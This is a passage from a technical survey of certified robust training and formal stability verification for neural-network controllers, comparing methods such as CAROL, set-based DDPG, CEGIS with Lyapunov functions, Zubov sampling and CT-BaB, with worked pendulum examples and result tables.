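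Yang and colleagues tested CAROL on four walking and running robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. They trained with ε at 0.05 or 0.075 but certified the reward only at 1/255, which is 13 to 19 times smaller. Even at this smaller ε, the bounds were poor by 10 steps on the four-legged Ant and by 20 on HalfCheetah. CAROL's bounds were still consistently better than those for SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO, which apply the action penalty and the one-step loss, respectively, to the common algorithm PPO. Neither method trains for a bound over many steps.

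### How set-based reinforcement learning works

*Training Verifiably Robust Agents Using Set-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wendl, Koller and colleagues, 2024) extends zonotope-based training from classifiers to controllers. It builds on DDPG, an algorithm that trains two networks. The actor is the controller, and the critic predicts the total discounted reward that follows a given action in a given state. Ordinary training adjusts the critic to match observed rewards and the actor to output actions for which the critic predicts a high total.

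The set-based version replaces single values with sets:

1. The state s becomes a zonotope with centre s that contains every observation within ε.
2. The actor propagates this set and produces a zonotope A that encloses all the actions it might choose.
3. The system receives the centre of A, plus some noise for exploration, and returns a reward and the next state.
4. The critic propagates the observation and action sets together and produces a set Q of predicted returns. The two sets share variables, so the calculation keeps track of which action belongs to which observation.

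Write c for the centre of a set and d for its diameter. The critic minimises

½(c(Q) − y)² + (η_Q/ε) · ln d(Q),

where the target y is the observed reward plus the discounted prediction for the next state. The first term makes the prediction accurate, and the second makes its range narrow. The actor minimises

−c(Q) + (η_μ/ε) · [ω · Σ ln d(Aⱼ) + (1 − ω) · ln d(Q)],

where the sum runs over the components of the action, such as the thrust of each rotor. The weight ω decides whether the penalty falls on the range of actions or on the range of predicted returns. With ω = 1, the critic can remain an ordinary network that handles single points. Wendl and colleagues call this variant SA-PC, for "set-based actor, point-based critic", and the full version SA-SC.

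The gradient of such a loss is a set. Suppose the critic's output is Q = 5 + 0.3s − 0.1t, where s and t range over [−1, 1], so Q runs from 4.6 to 5.4. Suppose also that the target is 5.2 and that ε = 0.1 and η_Q = 0.01, the published settings. The accuracy term contributes a gradient of −0.2 at every point. The diameter term adds 0.25s − 0.25t, which is 0.5 at the top of the set and −0.5 at the bottom. The total gradient is 0.3 at the top, −0.2 at the centre and −0.7 at the bottom. Training moves against the gradient, so the centre rises towards the target while the ends move closer together.

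The logarithm has no lower limit as the diameter approaches zero, so a heavy penalty can favour a nearly constant network. When Wendl and colleagues raised η_Q to 1, the critic became so insensitive that reward fell at small noise levels and training had difficulty converging. A very large η_μ also slowed or prevented convergence.

### What the experiments measured

The actor and critic were small, with two hidden layers of 64 and 32 ReLUs. Wendl and colleagues trained them with ε = 0.1 and averaged over five random seeds. Four of the tasks were small enough for closed-loop verification:

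- The 1D quadrotor has two state variables, altitude and vertical speed, and must reach and hold a target altitude over 3 seconds.
- The inverted pendulum also has two state variables and must balance upright for 3 seconds.
- The navigation task has four, two for position and one each for heading and speed. A vehicle must drive around a square obstacle to a goal within 8 seconds.
- The 2D quadrotor has six, covering two directions of motion and its tilt, and must stabilise at a point over 3 seconds.

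The baselines were standard DDPG, three methods that train on attacked observations (Naive, Grad and MAD), and RORL, which smooths the policy with adversarial examples. Naive and Grad use different searches to find a damaging observation, while MAD looks for the observation that changes the action most.

For each agent, the toolbox CORA computed sets enclosing every state the system could reach from a given starting state under any sequence of observation errors within ε. The reward in these tasks is minus a weighted distance from the goal, so the farthest point of each reachable set gives a lower bound on the reward at that time. Adding these bounds gives what the paper calls verified performance. This bound is deterministic, unlike CAROL's, but it requires known equations of motion and holds for the real system only as far as these equations are right.

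In the best case, set-based agents could be verified at values of ε 9 times larger than agents from standard training could. Their verified performance also fell more slowly as ε grew on all the benchmarks. On the 1D quadrotor, the proof of stability succeeded even at ε = 0.15, which is above the value used in training.

Wendl and colleagues also gave the navigation agents to four verification tools. The table shows the time each tool needed, in seconds.

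| Training | CORA | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach | NNV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 423 | 130 | failed | failed |
| Set-based | 2.0 | 20.7 | 4.5 | 1,903 |

CORA was more than 200 times faster on the set-based agent. However, CORA comes from the same research group as the set-based training method, and both use zonotopes, so CROWN-Reach's speed-up of about six times is a better guide to what other users can expect. JuliaReach and NNV also succeeded, which is further evidence that the benefit isn't specific to one verifier, although this comparison covers a single task.

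The choice between SA-PC and SA-SC depends on the expected noise. SA-PC gave the best verified performance at large ε but did worse at small ε, and intermediate values of ω recovered some of the lost performance. SA-PC took 1.6 to 1.9 times as long to train as standard DDPG on three of the small tasks, and SA-SC took 4 to 5 times as long. Replacing DDPG with TD3, a related algorithm with two critics, gave similar results overall.

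The overhead was larger on Hopper, a one-legged robot in MuJoCo, where SA-PC took almost 8 times as long as standard training. No available tool could compute reachable sets for this robot, so the evidence comes from simulation, with 50 runs under the MAD attack and 200 with random noise. The SA-PC agent had better worst-case returns than the baseline in both tests, but these results don't certify its robustness.

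### Does training on attacks protect only against those attacks?

Wendl and colleagues argue that adversarially trained agents resist mainly the attack they were trained on. On the 1D quadrotor and the pendulum, agents trained with the Naive and Grad attacks outperformed standard agents under the same attacks, but neither they nor the MAD agents had better verified performance than the standard agents.

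This supports a weaker conclusion than the one they draw. Verified performance can be low because some attack succeeds, or because the computed sets are loose even though the agent is robust. For example, De Palma's adversarially trained image classifier withstood a strong attack on most images, but a verifier could prove it robust on almost none of them. Showing that an agent is weak against other attacks requires finding one that succeeds.

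Zhang and colleagues designed two stronger attacks and report that earlier agents trained on attacks didn't reliably withstand them. They also cite an early experiment on the video game Pong, where adversarial training raised the score under attack from −21, the lowest possible, to only −5, out of a maximum of 21. Training on one attack thus doesn't reliably protect against others, though it may still give some protection.

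### The cost in reward

The table gives the average reward that Yang and colleagues measured over 100 episodes on their four simulated robots, first without noise and then under the MAD attack at the training radius. MBPO, the algorithm on which they built CAROL, has no robust training.

| Robot and ε | MBPO | SA-PPO | RADIAL-PPO | CAROL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, 0.075 | 3,246 / 2,874 | 3,424 / 3,214 | 3,547 / 3,100 | 3,290 / 3,201 |
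| Ant, 0.05 | 4,052 / 406 | 5,369 / 5,327 | 4,694 / 4,479 | 5,697 / 5,362 |
| HalfCheetah, 0.075 | 7,706 / 2,315 | 3,194 / 3,232 | 3,687 / 3,410 | 5,821 / 3,962 |
| Walker2d, 0.05 | 3,816 / 3,617 | 4,272 / 4,444 | 2,935 / 3,023 | 3,784 / 3,774 |

Comparing CAROL with MBPO gives the fairest estimate of how robust training affects reward. Without noise, CAROL's reward was 41% higher on Ant, 24% lower on HalfCheetah, and within about 1% on the other two. The HalfCheetah figure is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 2,402. SA-PPO and RADIAL-PPO start from a different algorithm, so robust training may not explain their low rewards on HalfCheetah. Zhang and colleagues also found that robust policies sometimes got higher rewards even without an adversary. In simulation, then, robustness at these radii doesn't always reduce reward. But it can make an agent more cautious. The SA-PC quadrotor moved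 more slowly and reached its target later.

Experiments on a physical robot were less encouraging. In *Adversarial Training is Not Ready for Robot Learning*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues (2021) trained a wheeled robot to follow a person, using a network that mapped 541 distance readings from a laser scanner to one of seven movements. They used interval bounds to train the network never to choose a forward movement when an object was less than 20 cm ahead. The mildest of three versions of this rule applied only when three neighbouring rays were short, while the stricter two applied when a single ray was short.

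The network with standard training completed all seven test scenarios. The certified networks completed five, four and none as the specification became stricter, and validation accuracy fell from 84.7% without certification to 53.2% at the strictest level. At the two milder levels, the certified networks failed only while the robot was moving forward, near the boundary of the situations where the rule applied. The standard network was still unsafe, because small changes to its readings could make it choose "forward" with a large object 10 cm away.

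The same robot used a second network to recognise gestures from camera images. Adversarial training at one brightness step per pixel left the number of misread gestures at 2, but training at two steps raised it to 18. This network had no certificate, so the loss of performance isn't limited to certified training.

Larger networks lose somewhat less accuracy to robust training. In *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning*, Lechner, Amini and colleagues (2022) tested 456 models on three tasks. Widening the laser network from 360,000 to 5.7 million parameters still left the mildest certified version at 78.7% accuracy, against 85.2% with standard training. In the earlier robot tests, acceptable driving seemed to need more than 80%. In simulated driving from camera images, most networks with standard training completed all 200 runs in familiar conditions without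 a crash, but no network trained against strong attacks drove safely.

The gesture results are more encouraging. The largest vision transformer, trained with attacks on both its inputs and its weights, reached 88.9% accuracy on new images and 89.7% on attacked validation images. The most accurate standard network reached 94.1% on new images but only 0.8% on attacked validation images. Losing about 5 points of accuracy on new images may be acceptable where attacks are a real concern, though this robustness is empirical and has not been formally verified.

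This loss in performance is consistent with the simulated results. The laser certificate had to cover every combination of the remaining distances up to 3 or 4 metres, whereas the MuJoCo agents had to tolerate only small errors around each state. Lechner and colleagues found that the strictness of the specification affected real-world performance more than anything else. As with image classifiers, the loss depends heavily on the size of the set of inputs that the certificate must cover.

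### When robust actions do not give safe trajectories

Making each action less sensitive to noise can make the trajectory worse. Suppose the pendulum's controller uses the weaker rule u = −1.2θ − 1.2ω. An error of ε in both readings changes the torque by 2.4ε instead of 4ε, so this controller would count as more robust under a bound on single actions. It still balances the pendulum when the readings are exact. But a persistent error makes the pendulum settle 12ε from upright, because the correction is only slightly stronger than gravity. With ε = 0.01, the lean is 0.12 radian instead of 0.04.

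The action penalty in SA-PC favours weaker rules of this kind. The reward term counteracts this, but it can't measure the drift directly, because the system receives the action for the true state during training. The critic's diameter in SA-SC doesn't measure the drift either, since it reflects errors in one observation and not in a whole sequence. For this reason, reachability analysis after training remains essential, and some later methods penalise the reachable set itself.

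A bound on the error in each action gives a guarantee for the whole trajectory if there is also a proof of how the closed loop responds to such errors. If the pendulum starts upright at rest and the torque error is always at most e, the lean stays within e under the original rule and within 5e under the weaker rule.

The laser-guided robot has no such second proof. Lechner and colleagues describe its certificate as a guarantee that the robot never hits an obstacle, but the certified property covers only the network's output for a single scan. It doesn't include the robot's speed or stopping distance, and it allows the robot to reverse whatever is behind it.

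## Learning a controller and its stability proof from counterexamples

If engineers know a system's equations of motion, they can use a Lyapunov function V to prove that the whole closed loop is stable, which a bound on single actions does not prove. It is hard to guess a V that works for a neural controller, so researchers train the two together. They search for states where the proof fails, retrain on those states, and run a verifier once they find no more.

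### The conditions in discrete and continuous time

Let the target be x = 0. In discrete time, V must satisfy three conditions:

- V(0) = 0
- V(x) > 0 for every other state in the region
- V(f(x, π(x))) − V(x) ≤ −κV(x) for a fixed κ > 0

The third condition requires V to shrink by at least the fraction κ at every step. The braked pendulum with u = −2θ − 2ω and V = 3θ² + 2θω + ω² meets this condition with κ = 0.04, so after 100 steps V is less than 2% of its initial value.

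In continuous time, a differential equation ẋ = g(x) describes the closed loop, and the third condition becomes ∇V(x)·g(x) < 0, so V decreases along the motion. For small leans, the continuous pendulum has θ̇ = ω and ω̇ = −θ − 2ω. The gradient of V is (6θ + 2ω, 2θ + 2ω), and its dot product with (θ̇, ω̇) simplifies to −2θ² − 2ω², which is negative everywhere except at the target. A proof in discrete time doesn't automatically hold in continuous time, or vice versa. For example, the unbraked rule u = −2θ makes θ² + ω² grow by 1% per step in the discrete model but keeps it constant in the continuous one.

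The conditions also guarantee nothing once a trajectory leaves the region where they hold. Suppose a verifier has checked them on the box where θ and ω lie between −0.1 and 0.1. If the pendulum starts at a lean of 0.1 with an outward velocity of 0.1, V falls from 0.06 to 0.057, as required, but the lean grows to 0.11, outside the box. The certified region is therefore a sublevel set, the set of states where V(x) < ρ. A trajectory can't leave this set while V is falling, so if the whole set lies inside the box, the proof continues to apply. The largest such set for the pendulum has ρ = 0.0067 and fills 37% of the box.

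### How the loop works

Researchers call the method counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, or CEGIS:

1. Start with a candidate controller and a candidate V.
2. Search for states that violate one of the conditions.
3. Add these states to the training set and adjust both functions to reduce the violations.
4. Repeat until the search finds no violations, then verify the result.

In the first methods, the search and the final check were the same computation, so the loop ended with a proof.

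For the pendulum, suppose the controller stays fixed and the candidate is V = θ² + cθω + ω², starting with c = 0. The search finds that V rises from 0.01 to 0.0101 when the pendulum starts at rest with a lean of 0.1. The change in V at this state is 0.0001 − 0.001c, so training increases c. If training stops at c = 0.101, V falls from this state but still rises slightly from the same lean with an outward velocity of 0.003. A second round might raise c to 0.2. V then falls from every state except the target, which a verifier can prove.

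### Exact solvers inside the loop

*Neural Lyapunov Control* (Chang, Roohi and Gao, 2020) used this loop in continuous time. V is a network of smooth tanh units, because the condition needs V's gradient, and the controllers are almost always linear. Training starts from a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR), a standard linear controller computed from a linearised model. Each sampled state contributes max(0, −V) + max(0, ∇V·g) to the loss, and V(0)² is added once.

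Chang and colleagues searched for counterexamples with dReal, an SMT solver that decides, within a small numerical error, whether any real numbers satisfy a logical formula. If dReal reports no violation, none exists. A reported violation may be spurious because of the numerical error, but then it only adds a harmless training point. The formula excludes a tiny ball around the target, where rounding errors would dominate.

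A stability guarantee can be unsound even when the solver is correct, if the problem was set up wrongly. In the published code for a path-following vehicle, the controller always outputs zero at the target, but the vehicle needs a nonzero input to stay there. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2025) point out in *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* that the target is therefore not an equilibrium, so the guarantee is unsound.

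*Lyapunov-stable neural-network control* (Dai, Landry and colleagues, 2021) moves to discrete time and trains neural controllers. The controller, V and the model of the dynamics are all networks of leaky ReLUs, which multiply negative inputs by a small constant instead of setting them to zero. The change in V is therefore piecewise linear, so a mixed-integer program can find the state with the largest violation, using a yes-or-no variable for each unit whose input could have either sign. Training can add the solver's counterexamples to a growing data set or follow the gradient of the largest violation directly. This produced controllers for a pendulum and for quadrotors in two and three dimensions. However, the proof applies to the network that approximates the dynamics, so a proof for the original equations would also need a bound on the approximation error.

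A piecewise linear network is usually flat or tilted around the target, so it can't be positive on every side. Dai and colleagues correct this by adding a cone-shaped term to V. In *Lyapunov Neural Network with Region of Attraction Search*, Wang, Andersson and Tron (2024) instead build V from pieces that increase along every ray from the target. This makes V positive by construction, so the solver only has to check that it decreases. They report that training takes half as long as with Dai and colleagues' method. To enlarge the certified region, they check the decrease only on a sublevel set, then expand that set step by step.

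Wu, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Lyapunov Control for Discrete-Time Systems*, kept the mixed-integer verifier but used gradient-based checks during training. Their largest reported system was PVTOL, a model of a vertical take-off aircraft with six state variables, but an error in their code invalidates that result. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2024), in *Lyapunov-stable Neural Control for State and Output Feedback*, found that the code skipped every state in which any variable was below 0.1 in absolute value, when it should have skipped only those in which all six were. This left about 47% of the box unchecked instead of one millionth. Yang and colleagues could not complete training on PVTOL with the corrected code, so the largest remaining system is the four-variable cart-pole.

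### Dropping the condition outside the certified region

Dai and colleagues first proved that V decreases throughout a chosen box, then took the largest sublevel set of V that fit inside it. Wu and colleagues did the same. This method wastes effort on the corners of the box, which are outside the certified region, and it limits the size of that region because the sublevel set can't grow once it touches a side of the box.

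Yang and colleagues introduced the condition that the α,β-CROWN tutorial also uses. It applies only to states in the box where V(x) < ρ, and requires that V decrease and the next state stay in the box. The certified region can therefore extend to the sides of the box. In the pendulum example, ρ can be 0.03, because every state in the box with V below 0.03 leads to another state in the box. The region fills 90% of the box instead of 37%, with the same controller and V.

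The new condition also makes training easier. Requiring V to decrease everywhere in the box forces the whole box to lie inside the true region of attraction. For a quadrotor moving in a vertical plane, with six state variables, gradient search always found violations of the old condition, so there was never a model worth verifying. Under the new one, the loss at a state is

max(0, min(violation, ρ − V(x))),

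where the violation combines any failure of V to decrease with the distance by which the next state leaves the box. States outside the certified region contribute nothing. Because shrinking the region would also reduce this loss, a second term penalises chosen states for which V is still above ρ.

Yang and colleagues also removed the solver from the training loop. They find counterexamples by projected gradient descent (PGD), which follows the gradient of the violation and moves the point back whenever it leaves the box. A graphics processor can run many searches at once. These searches can't prove that no counterexamples exist, so α,β-CROWN verifies the finished model, and bisection on ρ finds the largest value that can be proved.

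Verification took 33 seconds for a pendulum, 39 seconds for path tracking and 1.1 hours for the quadrotor. The method also handled controllers that can't observe the full state. A second network, called an observer, estimates the state from measurements. The proof also covers the estimation error, which doubles the number of variables. A quadrotor with a six-ray lidar had eight variables in total and took 8.9 hours. The sensors in these proofs are exact, so the only uncertainty is in the starting state and its estimate. The controllers were small, with two to four layers of eight units.

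### Using Zubov's equation to find the edge of the region

A Lyapunov function can certify a region without showing how much further the true region of attraction extends. For example, under the rule u = −x, trajectories of ẋ = x³ + u converge if they start between −1 and 1, and diverge if they start outside this interval. V = x² proves convergence for starting points between −0.5 and 0.5, but that proof does not show that the region could be twice as wide.

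Zubov's theorem uses a stricter equation to identify the edge. It requires a function W that is 0 at the target, lies between 0 and 1 elsewhere in the region, approaches 1 at its boundary, and satisfies

∇W(x)·g(x) = −Ψ(x)(1 − W(x)),

where Ψ is positive away from the target. The region of attraction is then exactly the set where W < 1. In the example, W = x² satisfies the equation with Ψ = 2x², and it reaches 1 at x = −1 and x = 1, the true edges.

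One general solution is W(x) = tanh(a∫‖x(t)‖ᵖ dt), where the integral runs over the whole future trajectory from x, and a and p are positive constants. If the trajectory never settles, the integral is infinite and W is 1. Simulating every trajectory to the end would be slow, so Li and colleagues simulate a short stretch, often about 50 steps of 0.001 seconds, and use the network's value at the end point to account for the rest of the trajectory. The training loss compares the network's output with this estimate and penalises the network for violating Zubov's equation.

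The first stage of their method trains the controller and V together, keeping V between 0 and 1 so that it can approximate W. Half of the training states come from inside the current estimate of the region, and gradient search pushes the other half towards V = 1. Training only on states outside the estimated region could make it collapse, while training only on states inside gives no signal to enlarge it. Random sampling doesn't provide this balance in higher dimensions. For the cart-pole, the final region filled less than 1% of the training box, so few random samples would land inside it.

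During this stage, the method periodically simulates trajectories from inside the estimated region and extends the box to include every state that a converging trajectory visits. In one run, the box for a pendulum with a small motor grew from covering angles of up to 1 radian from upright to covering angles of up to 27.6 radians, more than four full turns. The model treats positions a full turn apart as different states, so part of the added volume repeats the same physical positions.

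The second stage is CEGIS with gradient search. An extra penalty keeps V close to its earlier shape, so that removing counterexamples doesn't destroy the estimate of the region.

### How much larger the certified regions are

Li and colleagues trained each system five times and compared the average volume of the regions with the volumes from earlier methods, including CT-BaB, which trains on certified bounds. The table shows the best earlier result for each system.

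| System (state variables) | Best earlier volume | Two-stage volume | Ratio | Strongest check passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Van der Pol oscillator (2) | 20.2 | 57.6 | 2.9 | Formal proof |
| Double integrator (2) | 130 | 303 | 2.3 | Formal proof |
| Pendulum, large torque (2) | 488 | 2,947 | 6.0 | Formal proof |
| Pendulum, small torque (2) | 306 | 1,169 | 3.8 | Formal proof |
| Path tracking, large input (2) | 24.1 | 122 | 5.1 | Formal proof |
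| Path tracking, small input (2) | 14.9 | 73.8 | 5.0 | Formal proof |
| Cart-pole (4) | 0.93 | 306 | 330 | Formal proof |
| PVTOL (6) | 49.9 | 19,100 | 383 | Gradient search |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | 44.5 | 6.6 million | 149,000 | Gradient search |

The paper's main claim is that its regions are 5 to 150,000 times larger, but the gain was between 2 and 4 times on three of the two-variable systems. The 150,000-fold gain is for the quadrotor, whose region has no formal proof of convergence. For this system, the verifier proved only that trajectories starting in a smaller set, where V ≤ 0.2, never leave it.

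The size of the training box also explains much of the quadrotor result. Yang and colleagues' box for this system has a volume of about 2,700, so even a region that filled it would be over 2,400 times smaller than the new one. Expanding the box is an advantage of the two-stage method, but the ratio doesn't measure how well each method trains within the same limits. The earlier methods also used discrete-time models, while the two-stage results are for continuous time.

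The strongest proved gain is on the cart-pole, where the two-stage method succeeded in all five runs, while the method behind the earlier result in the table succeeded in only one.

Even the formal proofs leave out a small set around the target. They show that every trajectory from the certified region enters this set and stays there, but not that it converges to the target. In the examples that Li and colleagues measured, the set made up less than 0.1% of the certified region.

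The ablations removed one part of the method at a time and were run on the cart-pole and the quadrotor. With random sampling in place of Zubov-guided sampling, no run passed any check, not even the one that only simulated sampled trajectories. CEGIS without the first stage failed in the same way. With the first stage alone, every run passed the trajectory check, but gradient search still found violations of the Lyapunov condition, so V did not yet prove that the controller was stable.

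A three-dimensional quadrotor with twelve state variables reached the same point. More than a million simulated trajectories from the estimated region converged, but after CEGIS, longer gradient searches often still found violations.

### Separating the verifier from the training

A larger certified region can come from a better-trained model or from a verifier that proves more about the same model. To test the verifier's effect separately, Yang and colleagues applied theirs to models trained with Wu and colleagues' code. It certified larger regions for the same pendulum and path-tracking models. Verification took 129 seconds on the cart-pole, compared with 448 for the mixed-integer verifier, but was slightly slower on the pendulum, where start-up took most of the time. Training with the new condition then enlarged the regions further.

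Li and colleagues compared α,β-CROWN with dReal on their own trained models. On the six two-variable systems, α,β-CROWN took 3 to 4 seconds, while dReal took from 114 seconds to almost 11 hours. The verifier alone therefore made the process 30 to 10,000 times faster, a slightly wider range than the 40 to 10,000 in the paper's summary. On the cart-pole, α,β-CROWN took 21 hours and dReal returned no answer.

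The clearest separation comes from Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026), in *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*. They extended the approach to systems with disturbances and uncertain dynamics, using a property called robust dissipativity. It has two parts. The state must never leave the certified region under any allowed disturbance or model error, and a storage function V, similar to a Lyapunov function, must satisfy

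V(x_K) − V(x₀) ≤ Σ s(d_k, e_k),

where the sum runs over the first K steps, d is the disturbance and e is the output of interest. The choice of s sets the requirement. With s = γ²‖d‖² − ‖e‖², the total squared output can't exceed γ² times the total squared disturbance, plus the initial value of V. With s = 0, V can never rise.

Training uses random states and the most damaging combinations of state, disturbance and model error that gradient search finds. When the search finds no violations for several rounds, the training box expands as in the two-stage method. After training, bisection with α,β-CROWN finds the largest provable ρ.

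Both experiments used a pendulum whose motor can barely hold it horizontal. In one, γ was 100 and an unknown torque of up to 10% of the motor's limit disturbed the pendulum. In the other, the actual torque could differ from the commanded torque by up to 25%. The baseline uses linear matrix inequalities (LMIs), an older technique that replaces each nonlinearity with quadratic bounds. Each area is in rad²/s and is followed by the verification time.

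| Method | Disturbance | Uncertain torque |
|---|---|---|
| LMI, initial controller and V | 0.16 (2 seconds) | 0.80 (2 seconds) |
| α,β-CROWN, initial controller and V | 8.2 (9 minutes) | 6.0 (21 minutes) |
| α,β-CROWN, only V trained | 10.8 (33 minutes) | 7.1 (99 minutes) |
| α,β-CROWN, controller and V trained | 12.5 (26 minutes) | 8.1 (96 minutes) |

In the disturbance experiment, the certified area grew by a factor of 78. Changing the verifier alone accounted for a factor of 51, and training added a further factor of 1.52. Most of the gain from training came from training V, and training the controller as well added a factor of only 1.16. With uncertain torque, changing the verifier enlarged the area by a factor of 7.6, and training added a factor of 1.35.

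The limit on the output is also weak. The disturbance can be as large as 0.075 newton-metres, so γ = 100 allows the root mean square of the state (lean and velocity combined) to reach 7.5 in the long run. The more useful guarantee is that the pendulum never leaves the certified region.

### Why verification can be slow when no counterexample is known

Gradient search tests individual states, while a verifier has to bound every box of states, and a condition that holds everywhere can still have loose bounds. The continuous pendulum shows how this happens. Before simplification, the rate of change of V is

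(6θ + 2ω)·ω + (2θ + 2ω)·(−θ − 2ω).

On the box where θ is between 0.03 and 0.05 and ω is between −0.01 and 0.01, the true rate is never above −0.0018. Interval arithmetic bounds each factor separately and gives an upper limit of +0.0028, so the verifier has to split the box. For a box of the same size around a lean of 0.1, the upper limit is −0.0044 and the proof succeeds without a split.

Near the target, the true decrease shrinks with the square of the distance, while the looseness for a box of fixed size shrinks only in proportion to the distance. The boxes must therefore halve in width each time the distance halves, so no finite number of boxes reaches the target. This is one reason proofs leave out a small set around the target.

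Linear relaxation also handles products poorly, and the continuous-time condition multiplies the gradient of V by the dynamics. Li and colleagues say this is why they could not formally verify their full six-variable regions. They developed tighter relaxations for the derivatives of tanh and sigmoid units, but the products remain difficult.

Small violations can also remain at the edge of the region after training. When Li and colleagues' verifier finds one, it adjusts the thresholds on V to exclude it and keeps the boxes it has already proved. It therefore doesn't have to restart the whole proof for every new threshold, as it would with bisection.

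Training can make the proof harder. In Junnarkar and colleagues' disturbance experiment, gradient search and α,β-CROWN gave the same area, 8.2, before training. After training, gradient search found no violations in an area of 13.1, but α,β-CROWN could prove only 12.5, and verification took almost three times as long. Junnarkar and colleagues attribute the gap to looser bounds on the more complex V.

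The CEGIS loss doesn't correct this, because it falls to zero once every known counterexample satisfies the condition, even if the bounds around it are loose. Yang and colleagues add a penalty on the size of the weights, which tends to tighten the bounds, but only indirectly.

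## Training on certified bounds over the whole state region

*Certified Training with Branch-and-Bound* (Shi, Hsieh and Zhang, 2024) tightens the bounds directly by including them in the training loss. Its method, CT-BaB, covers a large search box of states with small boxes and computes a certified bound on the worst violation in each. It then adjusts the controller and the Lyapunov function V to lower these bounds, and splits boxes whose bounds remain too loose.

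### From a violation at a state to a bound on a box

CT-BaB works in discrete time and uses Yang and colleagues' condition, which applies only inside the certified region. For a state x with next state x′, the violation is

g(x) = min{ρ − V(x), max(0, V(x′) − (1 − κ)V(x)) + e(x′)},

where e(x′) adds up how far each coordinate of x′ lies outside the search box. The condition holds wherever g is zero or negative.

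CEGIS reduces g at individual states, while CT-BaB reduces a certified upper bound on g over a whole box. The braked pendulum shows the difference. With V = 3θ² + 2θω + ω² and κ = 0.01, the expression V(x′) − 0.99V(x) simplifies to

−0.16θ² + 0.04θω − 0.16ω².

This is negative everywhere except at the target, so a search finds no counterexample and the CEGIS loss is zero. But on the box where θ is between 0.04 and 0.08 and ω is between −0.1 and 0.1, interval arithmetic gives the three terms upper limits of −0.000256, 0.00032 and 0. Their sum is 0.000064, so the box remains unproved and the certified loss is still positive.

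Training can lower this bound by changing V. For V = 3θ² + cθω + ω², raising c from 2 to 2.1 lowers the bound to −0.000112, which is enough to verify the box. The true worst value falls only from about −0.00025 to −0.00027, so most of the improvement comes from a tighter bound.

In a real model the expression doesn't simplify, so CT-BaB bounds the whole expression with CROWN and uses interval arithmetic only for the networks' hidden layers. Shi and colleagues chose interval arithmetic for those layers because it is fast to compute and may make training easier.

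### The other two terms in the loss

The second term comes from a gradient search for violations inside each box, which takes ten steps, each a quarter of the box's size. In their α,β-CROWN tutorial, Li and colleagues note that the search finds counterexamples more efficiently in small boxes.

The third term, like the one in Yang and colleagues' method, keeps the certified region from collapsing. At each training step, CT-BaB draws random states from the search box and calculates the share with V below ρ, which is fixed at 1. If that share is below a target, it penalises the states where V is too high.

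The target share is the only setting that Shi and colleagues tuned for individual systems. They used 60% to 90% for the pendulum and path-tracking tasks and 10% for the others.

Yang and colleagues' version needs a list of states that the region should contain, and they chose these states with the help of a linear-quadratic regulator (LQR). CT-BaB doesn't need such a list. It also starts from random weights, whereas the earlier methods first fit the networks to an LQR solution.

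### Splitting boxes and passing them to the verifier

CT-BaB starts training from a coarse grid of boxes. For the planar quadrotor, which has six state variables, the grid has 46,336 boxes, and each training step uses a batch of 30,000. After the first 100 steps, CT-BaB begins to split boxes whose bounds are still positive. It replaces each of these boxes with two smaller ones, split along the axis that improves the loss most.

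In the pendulum example with c = 2, halving the range of θ gives bounds of −0.000016 and −0.000256, which proves both halves. Halving the range of ω proves the half with negative velocities but leaves the other unproved, with a bound of 0.000064. CT-BaB would therefore split along θ.

By the end of training, the quadrotor's search box has been split into 29 million smaller boxes. CROWN's bounds verify 95.6% of them directly, and α,β-CROWN has to split the rest further. Shi and colleagues modified the verifier to load the boxes from training, because it would normally start again from the whole search box and probably split it differently.

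Loading these boxes doesn't weaken the proof, because the verifier recomputes every bound for the finished model. The boxes only have to cover the whole search box, and splitting a box in half preserves that coverage.

### Verification time and region size

The table compares CT-BaB with Yang and colleagues' CEGIS method, except for the cart-pole, where it uses Wu and colleagues' earlier result. The last two columns give the volume of the certified region, which Shi and colleagues estimated by counting grid points.

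| System (state variables) | Earlier time | CT-BaB, from scratch | CT-BaB, boxes loaded | Earlier volume | CT-BaB volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, large torque (2) | 33 s | 12.4 s | 1.8 s | 239 | 505 |
| Pendulum, small torque (2) | 25 s | 12.0 s | 2.2 s | 187 | 458 |
| Pendulum, only angle measured (4) | 94 s | 48.8 s | 5.3 s | 6.26 | 12.2 |
| Path tracking, large input (2) | 39 s | 19.2 s | 3.0 s | 18.3 | 20.8 |
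| Path tracking, small input (2) | 34 s | 17.2 s | 3.6 s | 10.5 | 14.0 |
| Cart-pole (4) | 2.2 min | 68 s | 2.7 s | 0.037 | 1.35 |
| PVTOL (6) | none | 109 s | 16 s | none | 47.0 |
| Planar quadrotor (6) | 1.1 h | 144 s | 49 s | 3.29 | 54.4 |
| Quadrotor with lidar (8) | 8.9 h | over 12 h | 0.8 h | 6.7 × 10⁻⁹ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

CT-BaB certified a larger region than earlier work on every system that had an earlier result. It also trained a controller for PVTOL, where Wu and colleagues' training stopped working after an error in their code was fixed.

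The shorter verification times come from both the new model and loading the training boxes into the verifier. On the planar quadrotor, the new model reduced the time from 1.1 hours to 144 seconds, a factor of about 27. Loading the boxes reduced it to 49 seconds, a further factor of 3. Most of the speed-up on this system therefore remains when the verifier starts without the boxes.

On the quadrotor with lidar, verification time depends on the loaded boxes. With them, the verifier finished the new model in 0.8 hours, compared with 8.9 hours for the CEGIS model. Without them, it had not finished after 12 hours, so loading the boxes made verification at least 15 times faster. The drop from 8.9 to 0.8 hours therefore doesn't show that certified training alone made verification faster. The new model may not be harder to verify, though, because its region is 164 times larger.

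The comparison doesn't test a CEGIS model with a similar set of ready-made boxes, which would measure the effect of training more precisely. The CEGIS times also match those Yang and colleagues had already published. If Shi and colleagues didn't measure them again, a faster verifier or better hardware may explain part of the difference.

The first version of the CT-BaB paper reported a verification time of 11.5 minutes for the planar quadrotor, and the tutorial still describes the model as 5 times faster to verify than a CEGIS-trained one. The current time without loaded boxes is almost five times lower than 11.5 minutes, and the region is still about 16 times larger than the CEGIS one. Changes to the model, the verifier or the hardware could each explain the shorter time.

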